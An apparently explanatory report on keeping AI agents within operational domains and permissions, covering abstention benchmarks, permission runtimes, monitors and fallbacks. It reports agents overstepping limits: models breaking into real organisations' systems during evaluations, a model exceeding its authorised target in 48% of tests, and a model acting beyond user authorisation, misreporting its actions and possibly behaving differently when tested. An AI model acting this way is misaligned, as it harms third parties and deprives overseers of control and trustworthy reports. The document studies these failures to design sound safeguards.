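*AbstentionBench* (2025) is a collection of datasets for testing whether models abstain from questions that have no proper answer. The questions fall into this category for one of six reasons: they leave out necessary information, ask something nobody knows, contain a false assumption, are a matter of opinion, have several possible meanings, or have an answer that has changed since the model was trained. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of questions nobody can answer to almost none on a set of medical questions.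 Larger models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Questions whose answers have become outdated are a form of concept drift. Someone who asks who the health minister is uses the same words in 2026 as in 2024, so a monitor that flags unusual inputs won't detect the change. *AbstentionBench* found that models' abstention on questions of this type got worse as their accuracy improved, whereas on mathematics problems with missing information the two improved together. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is also better at abstaining when it should.

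Changes in the input itself seem to matter less, up to a point. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models tolerate mild changes because their training data are so broad, but may degrade abruptly when they meet a different language or very specialised jargon. An abrupt decline is awkward for a runtime check because it gives less warning than a gradual one.

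*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain even though their internal values indicate whether a problem has a solution. A monitor that reads those values might therefore detect unanswerable questions even when the model's reply gives no sign of them. But such a monitor depends on the same model whose reliability is in doubt, and monitors of this type did badly on damaged runway images.

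Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that abstains with a fixed phrase, "I don't know". Ordinary software can detect this phrase by an exact match, so a product could automatically pass the question to a person. The paper evaluates the model on 8,220 prompts from *AbstentionBench*, of which 44.7% have no proper answer. The rest are answerable, so a model that always abstains scores poorly. As with domain monitors, a test set with so many unanswerable questions makes the model's abstentions look more trustworthy than they would be in use.

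### Drifting out of a domain and acting outside permissions

An agent can exceed its authorised scope while the conditions around it stay the same, whereas a car usually leaves its domain because something around it changes. Suppose the invoice agent may pay known suppliers but may not change their bank details. A payment bounces, and the agent finds an email with a new account number, updates the record and pays again. A monitor that checks operating conditions detects no exit, because the invoice is in English, the amount is small and the supplier is on the list. But the agent has changed the bank details without permission, and the email may be fraudulent.

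The two kinds of limit need different checks. The developer can only estimate whether an invoice is too unusual for the agent, with all the errors described above. Permission to edit bank details is a setting in the accounting software, which can block the edit without processing the invoice at all. In this respect, agents are easier to check than cars, because a developer can define the boundary exactly and enforce it outside the model.

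*Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime of this kind, the software layer through which an agent uses its tools. It grants access according to the task, the type of operation and its possible side effects, and relies on permission settings and requests for consent instead of trusting the model's proposed actions. It also restricts long-term memory so that what an agent stores in one session doesn't silently extend its authority in the next. The paper acknowledges that secure tools and robust models are still needed. A permission can also be correct but too broad, since an agent that is allowed to send emails can send a harmful one.

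*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the ODD directly to agents. It lists 52 possible uses in nine lines of financial business, and for each use the domain covers the data, customers, jurisdiction, scope and consequences of failure. When several agents work together, the combined domain includes the union of their separate domains and the channel through which they exchange messages, tasks and credentials. It makes sense for evaluators to examine at least the union, but it is too broad as a limit on use. If one agent is designed for British customers and the next in the chain for loans under £10,000, a task that passes through both has to satisfy both limits.

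### A false belief about the environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The models treated these systems as part of the exercise.

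Both kinds of limit failed here. The operating condition "no internet access" was false from the start, so there was no exit during the run for a monitor to detect. The authorised scope was incomplete because the prompt didn't limit where the models could look. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in and out of scope.

The condition was easy to measure because a simple program can try to reach the internet from the test machine before a test starts, and that check doesn't depend on the model. Anthropic lists validating every internet path and monitoring the logs live among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

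The three models behaved differently as evidence accumulated that the systems were real. The oldest carried on. Another considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped without being prompted, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. They do show a weakness of relying on an agent to detect when it has left its operational domain, because a model that believes it is in a simulation can explain away evidence that it isn't.

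The incidents also show that false alarms are easier to tolerate in a later review than in a live service. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A monitor with 99% specificity would have flagged about 1,410 harmless runs along with those six. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 118 hours, which is reasonable for a later review. Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after it began its review. In a live service, the same monitor would interrupt about 1,410 legitimate tasks.

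### When the agent pushes against the boundary

Developers train agents to finish tasks, and sometimes a limit of the domain is the only thing preventing an agent from finishing. A car has no comparable reason to leave its domain, unless its route leads out of it. How often an agent leaves its domain therefore depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on its surroundings, and an evaluation with easy tasks will underestimate the rate.

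In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test for this problem that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The GPT-6 Astra system card also describes the model as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope.

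Even if an agent never exceeds its scope in 300 test runs, its true rate of doing so could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, if a company's agents attempted 10,000 hard tasks a day, they would exceed their scope about 100 times a day. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Inaccurate reports are a particular problem for runtime checks, because a monitor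 that relies on the agent's own account of its actions will miss the ones that matter most.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model did improve at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles. This resembles choosing a threshold for a chatbot. The invoice agent is useless if it stops at every obstacle, but an agent trained hard to overcome obstacles may treat a limit on its permissions as another obstacle. The regression also means that a developer has to repeat scope tests for every new version, as a car maker has to after retraining a pedestrian detector.

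OpenAI has since reported better results. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language report from November 2026 that cites The Verge, GPT-6 Cyber crossed its limits in fewer than 1% of tests, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. OpenAI remains concerned that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so it tries to make the tests resemble real use. A car doesn't behave differently under test unless someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines' emissions controls. An agent might, which weakens any estimate of how often it will leave its domain in service.

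OpenAI has also put more of its limits outside the model. The Insider reports that the company resumed training in October after a pause, with stronger safeguards and the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, lists alignment, sandboxes (isolated environments), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Only alignment relies on the model to respect its limits. Four outside organisations will also assess the company's models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. The article also reports that California has sued OpenAI over 80 alleged incidents of "loss of control". If that number is roughly right, outsiders have seen only a small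 part of the evidence on how often agents exceed their limits.

### Refusing, asking or stopping half-way

A domain check for an agent also needs a fallback. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for an agent to halt, refuse or escalate to a person when it recognises that it is outside its assessed domain, and each agent's profile specifies which. The best choice depends mostly on how much the agent has already done.

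An agent can refuse before it has acted, much as a Level 3 feature will not start in a snowstorm. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests this in simulated workplaces by changing colleagues' messages so that they ask about things the agent has no information on. The agent should then admit its limits, ask for clarification or stop. Inventing an answer to seem helpful counts as a failure. Refusing at this point does little harm, since the colleague can ask someone else.

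Asking a person is the counterpart of a handover request, with the big advantage that most office tasks can wait an hour. The difficulty is the number of requests. If a check on each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a task of n steps has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm. That is about 18% for 20 steps and 63% for 100. Someone who supervises 50 of the 100-step tasks a day would get at least one unnecessary request in about 32 of them, and might soon approve requests without reading them.

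OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes controls for always-on agents that could reduce these interruptions. Users define in advance what an agent may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts. Limiting approval requests to payments and outgoing emails, for example, might leave two in a 100-step task, which would cut the chance of an unnecessary interruption from 63% to about 2%. The remaining steps would depend on permissions that block the action outright.

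Stopping an agent can be less safe than stopping a car, because a parked car is usually in a stable state and a half-finished transaction often isn't. Suppose a check halts the invoice agent after it has sent a payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid. The next person or agent to open the file may pay the supplier again.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives an algorithm for a runtime monitor that partly addresses this. The monitor adds each of the agent's actions to a tamper-evident record, then tests the record against a list of safety properties. If the record violates one, the monitor pauses the agent, undoes the work or alerts a person. If the result is inconclusive, it increases a counter. As written, the algorithm evaluates an event only after observing it, so it detects a forbidden payment once the payment is in the record. An edit to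 a file can be undone, but a bank may not return the money, and nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read. Actions that can't be reliably undone have to be checked before the agent takes them.

The order of the work matters too. The invoice agent could prepare every payment as a draft, and a person or a simple program could then release them all in one step. If a check halts the agent before then, the fallback is to delete the drafts. Under this approach, an agent would start an irreversible step only if the system could finish it or clean up without the model. This is close to the proposal that a remotely operated vehicle should only go where it can stop safely without its operator.

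*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for vehicles, drones and robots. The general-purpose model would stay out of the trusted core, its outputs would be checked independently wherever correctness can be specified, and each component would report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail. A monitor would switch to a verified safe controller if the learned one became unsafe. The paper sets out a research agenda, and much of it depends on having such a controller. For a drone, that might be a program that lands it. For the invoice agent, it could be a short program that finds payments without a matching record and completes the record, which is feasible because accounting has fixed rules. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email has no obvious equivalent, since the right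 way to abandon a negotiation depends on what the agent has already promised.

Delegation between agents complicates the fallback further. If the invoice agent has asked a second agent to follow up with a supplier, halting the first doesn't halt the second, which may still hold the credentials it received. The stop signal has to reach every agent that received a task, and the system must withdraw any access the halted agent passed on.
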